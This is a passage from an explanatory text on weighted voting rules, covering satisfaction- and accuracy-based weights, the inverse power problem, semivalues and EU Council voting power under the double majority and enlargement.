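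This defence is weaker here than it was for the indices. Critics of the indices wanted to include particular alliances, which could change. The election data show a general difference between large and small electorates, which a drafter can allow for without knowing what any group wants. A drafter who doesn't know people's opinions also doesn't have to assume they are independent, because Straffin's model, like independence, favours neither side.

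A better reply is that the test concerns elections, where popular candidates and national campaigns move many voters at once. People's opinions on fishing quotas or product standards may be less closely linked. National campaigns also move opinion in several states in the same direction, whereas the linear rule assumes that groups are independent. The data are strong evidence against random voting, but they do not confirm everything the linear rule assumes.

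### The greatest total satisfaction

Weights that give people equal influence don't reflect how much people care about each decision. In *On the Weights of Nations*, Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson (2006) looked for the weights that give people the greatest total benefit from a council's decisions. Let Gⱼ be group j's average gain when the council decides the way the group's delegate votes instead of the other way. This gain is the benefit to members who agree with the delegate minus the loss to those who disagree.

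Someone who knows only how the delegates voted should expect a proposal to do more good than harm if the groups in favour have a larger total Gⱼ than the groups against. The best weights are therefore the Gⱼ, with a quota of half their total. If bad laws do more harm on average than good laws do good, the quota should be higher.

Suppose every person gains or loses one unit from the decision. In a group of 1,000,000 people, 60 percent typically agree with the delegate, so the net gain is 600,000 − 400,000 = 200,000. In a group of 300,000, 90 percent agree, so the net gain is 270,000 − 30,000 = 240,000. The smaller group should have more weight because its delegate's vote better reflects what its members want. If its members also cared twice as much, its weight should double to 480,000.

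If each of a group's n members votes at random, the majority outnumbers the minority by about √(2n/π) on average, so the best weights are again proportional to the square root of n. In a group of a million people, the average margin would be only about 800 votes.

Barberà and Jackson also considered groups made up of blocks whose members all think alike. With b blocks of m people each, the average margin is about m√(2b/π). If larger groups have more blocks of the same size, weights should follow the square root of population. If every group has the same number of blocks, so that larger groups have larger blocks, weights should be proportional to population.

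Real weights would be hard to base on strength of feeling, because nobody has a reliable way to compare how much different people care, and every group would have a reason to exaggerate. Population is easy to count, but it is a good substitute only if the groups are about equally united and have similar amounts at stake.

### The best chance of a correct answer

Some questions have a right answer that nobody yet knows, such as whether a dam is safe. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, found the best weights for such questions. If voter i is right with probability pᵢ, the weight should be

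wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)),

the natural logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. This assumes that the voters judge independently, that yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and that both kinds of mistake are equally costly. When independent pieces of evidence are combined, their odds multiply, so the logarithms add up. The side with the greater total weight is then the one more likely to be right.

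For example, suppose one voter is right 90 percent of the time and four others are right 70 percent of the time. The first gets a weight of ln 9 ≈ 2.20, and each of the others gets ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. The first voter wins with the support of any one of the others (3.04 to 2.54) but loses if all four disagree (2.20 to 3.39).

| Rule | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|
| One vote each | 89.0% |
| The most accurate voter decides alone | 90.0% |
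| Log-odds weights | 91.7% |

A voter who is right exactly half the time gets no weight. A voter who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because the opposite of their opinion is useful evidence. Weighting voters this way makes sense for combining forecasts but would be unacceptable in a parliament.

A group's size should affect its weight only if it makes the group more accurate. Suppose each person is right 51 percent of the time and judges independently. The majority is right about 58 percent of the time in a group of 101 and about 66 percent of the time in a group of 401. A group's weight should be proportional to its log-odds of being right, which are 0.32 and 0.64 here, so a group four times as large should have about twice the weight. But if all the members rely on the same report, the majority is no more accurate than one person, and size should not affect the group's weight.

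The table shows how much more power or weight a group should have than one with a quarter as many members. The figures are for power when the aim is equal influence, and for weight under the other two aims.

| Aim | Members decide independently | Members strongly influenced by shared opinions or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | 2 times | 4 times |
| Greatest satisfaction, with equal stakes | 2 times | 4 times |
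| Best chance of a correct answer | 2 times, if each member is barely better than chance | The same |

### Parties in a proportional parliament

People belong to a region because they live there, but they choose a party largely for its opinions. A party's voters are therefore likely to agree with one another much more than they would if they voted at random. If they all agreed with their party, weighting each party by its number of voters would give the same result as a referendum.

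Seat-share weights maximise satisfaction even if a party's voters do not agree completely, as long as seats are proportional to votes, the quota is half, all parties' voters agree with their party to the same extent on average, and they have equal stakes. If one party's voters are evenly divided on most questions, or care much less than other people, the party should have less weight than its seat share.

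New Zealand's overhang breaks the first of these conditions. Labour won more party votes than National, so by this standard it should have slightly more weight.

The linear rule gives a different reason to favour seat shares. When parliament chooses a point on a scale, voters have equal influence if each party's Shapley–Shubik index matches its share of the votes. With seat shares as a rough substitute for vote shares, the indices of the five largest New Zealand parties are within 12 percent of this target, but Opportunity's is only about half of it. The rule also assumes that each party is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, but most parties stay on the same side for decades.

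The square-root rule is unsuitable for parties because it would reward them for splitting. If National's 40 seats gave it √40 ≈ 6.3 votes, it could split into two parties of 20 and have 8.9 votes between them. Countries can't easily split to gain votes, so the problem is less serious in an international council.

Seats are also a poor guide to accuracy, since winning votes doesn't show that a party is often right. If all members of parliament were equally accurate and judged independently, the best rule would be to count their votes individually instead of in blocs.

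### From power to weights

The rules for satisfaction and accuracy give weights directly, but the rules for equal influence give only a target for voting power. Finding weights and a quota that meet that target is called the *inverse problem*.

An exact solution rarely exists, because there are infinitely many possible targets but only a limited number of games. With three groups, the normalised Banzhaf index can produce only four distributions, apart from differences in which group gets which share:

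- 1, 0, 0
- 1/2, 1/2, 0
- 3/5, 1/5, 1/5
- 1/3, 1/3, 1/3

The best distribution of voting power depends on which errors matter most. If the target is 48, 37 and 15 percent, the distribution with the smallest squared errors is 1/2, 1/2, 0, which leaves the third group powerless. Keeping the largest percentage error as small as possible gives 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 instead.

More groups allow a closer match but make the search much harder. There are about 2.9 × 10⁴¹ simple games with nine voters. Only some of these are weighted, and Napel notes that a computer can list every weighted game with up to nine voters and choose the best. Integer programming, a method for optimising over whole numbers, can handle somewhat larger councils, but it may take too long with 12 or more voters.

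Most practical methods start with weights proportional to the target power and calculate the power those weights produce. They then raise the weights of groups with too little power, lower the weights of groups with too much, and repeat until the differences are small. Leech used such a method in 2002 to design weights for the EU Council. The limit theorems imply that in large councils with no dominant members, the starting weights usually produce power close to the target.

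Diakonikolas and Pavlou (2019), in *On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games*, note that nobody has proved how quickly such adjustments approach a good answer. Some other algorithms guarantee a close match in a reasonable time. But Diakonikolas and Pavlou proved that finding weights that exactly produce the target power values is computationally intractable under standard assumptions, for both the Penrose–Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik measures. Even checking whether proposed weights do so is intractable in general. This matters little for a council of 27, because a computer can calculate its power values quickly.

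The right target also depends on what the council decides. For votes that divide money, Michel Le Breton, Maria Montero and Vera Zaporozhets argued in 2012 that the nucleolus is the better measure of power, and compared it with population shares under past EU rules. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025) reports that the 2012 study found that large countries, especially Germany, had often received too little power and that fairer rules had been available.

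### Different rules with the same power

Beyond weighted games, each voter may have the same power under two different rules. Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, studied this for *semivalues*, a family of indices that includes the Penrose–Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index. A semivalue adds up a voter's swings and may count them differently depending on the size of the coalition the voter joins, but not on who is in it. If two rules give every voter the same number of swings at every coalition size, every semivalue gives each voter the same power under both rules.

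One of Fried's examples has five voters. Under both rules, any four of them can pass a proposal, and so can four of the possible trios.

| Rule | Winning trios |
|---|---|
| First | ABC, ADE, BDE, CDE |
| Second | ABD, ADE, BCE, CDE |

Under either rule, A, B and C each belong to two winning trios, and D and E each belong to three. Each voter also has the same number of swings under both rules when joining a losing trio, so every semivalue gives that voter the same power under both. But D and E can win with any third voter under the first rule, while under the second they cannot win with B alone.

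The two rules differ by a single trade. Exchanging C in ABC for D in BDE produces ABD and BCE. Under the first rule, ABC and BDE win and the new trios lose. Under the second, ABD and BCE win and the original trios lose. In a weighted game, a trade can never turn two winning trios into two losing ones, so neither rule can be represented by weights.

Fried checked all 7,579 simple games with five voters and found that 2,524 of them share their swing counts with at least one other game. None of the 3,285 weighted games is among them. Smaller searches among weighted games with six and seven voters also found no two with the same counts. Fried therefore conjectured that a weighted game never shares its swing counts with any other simple game.

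No other game has the same swing counts as a weighted game. This follows from a theorem that C. K. Chow published in 1961, which Diakonikolas and Pavlou also discuss. The swing counts determine how many coalitions win and how many of these each voter belongs to. If another game has the same counts, the weights of all its winning coalitions therefore add up to the same total as in the weighted game. But the winning coalitions in the weighted game are exactly those that meet the quota, so replacing any of them with the same number of losing coalitions would lower the total. The two games must therefore be identical.

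Swing counts therefore fully describe a parliament that adds up seats, but may not fully describe one whose rules combine several tests. A drafter comparing such rules should look at which coalitions can win as well as at the power indices.

### The Council of the European Union

Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski proposed in the 2000s that the EU Council should give each country a weight proportional to the square root of its population, and use their quota for bringing power shares close to weights. If wᵢ is country i's share of the total weight, this quota is

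q = ½(1 + √(Σ wᵢ²)).

This quota comes to 61.6 percent for the present 27 members, based on the population figures that Kovács and colleagues use. It removes the need to search for better weights, but only about 16 percent of proposals would pass if countries voted at random. A quota of half would let more proposals pass and increase total satisfaction, but would make influence slightly less equal.

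Poland argued for square-root weights during the treaty negotiations of 2007, but the EU kept its plan for a *double majority*. A proposal now needs the support of at least 55 percent of the member states, currently 15 of 27, which together must have at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A proposal that fails only the population test still passes unless at least four states oppose it, so 24 states can always pass one. This provision affects only a few of the 134 million possible divisions, and Kovács and colleagues leave it out of their calculations.

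The next table compares their estimates of power under the present rule with the shares the square-root rule would require.

| Country | Population | Square-root target | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.8% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 18.1% |
| France | 15.2% | 9.0% | 10.1% | 13.6% |
| Poland | 8.2% | 6.6% | 6.2% | 6.6% |
| Netherlands | 4.0% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
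| Belgium | 2.6% | 3.8% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Ireland | 1.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Malta | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

By the square-root rule, the four largest countries and the seven smallest have too much power, while those from Poland down to Ireland have too little. The population test favours the largest countries, and the test that counts states favours the smallest.

Under the linear rule, a country's power, measured by the Shapley–Shubik index, should be proportional to its population. By this standard, the seven largest countries have somewhat too little power and most of the others have too much. Germany is close to its target, but Malta has about seven times its share. Evidence from elections supports the linear rule more than the square-root rule, though a union of states may also have reasons to protect its smallest members that are unrelated to equal influence for individuals.

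Because the double majority is not a weighted game, the two indices can rank voters differently. Kovács and colleagues find that if the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia always voted together, they would have more power than Germany on the Banzhaf index but less on the Shapley–Shubik index.

Kovács and colleagues also estimate the effect of admitting more countries to the EU under the same rule. With six Western Balkan countries, the EU would have 33 members but only 3.9 percent more people. The largest current members would lose power and the smallest would gain it, another case of the paradox of new members. If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia joined as well, all 27 current members would have a smaller share of power than they do now.

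Rounding helps to explain the difference. The requirement of 55 percent of states means 15 out of 27 (55.6 percent), 19 out of 33 (57.6 percent) or 20 out of 36 (55.6 percent), so the test that favours small states is strictest with 33 members. France and Germany, voting as a bloc, would have 18.4 percent of Banzhaf power now, 14.0 percent with 33 members and 14.6 percent with 36.

Ukraine would score 5.4 percent on the Banzhaf index and 6.8 percent on the Shapley–Shubik index, ranking fifth among the 36 members, just ahead of Poland. This estimate assumes a population of nearly 41 million, from 2022 data. The war and emigration make the true number uncertain, and if it is below Poland's roughly 37 million, the two countries would swap places.

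The European Parliament has called for a new definition of the qualified majority that better balances larger and smaller countries. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on the institutional consequences* (2026) says this would require changing the EU's treaties. The treaties already allow governments to replace unanimity with the existing double majority in some areas, but only if they all agree. For a small country, losing unanimity could matter more than any new set of weights. Malta, for example, can block a decision alone under unanimity but needs many allies under the double majority. Albanian Daily News' *EU Roadmap for a Larger Union, Proposing Major Changes to Decision-Making* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing unanimity for sanctions, other foreign policy and measures against tax fraud. Diplomats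 thought governments were unlikely to agree, according to Euronews' *EU Commission throws down the gauntlet on reforming the bloc* (2026).
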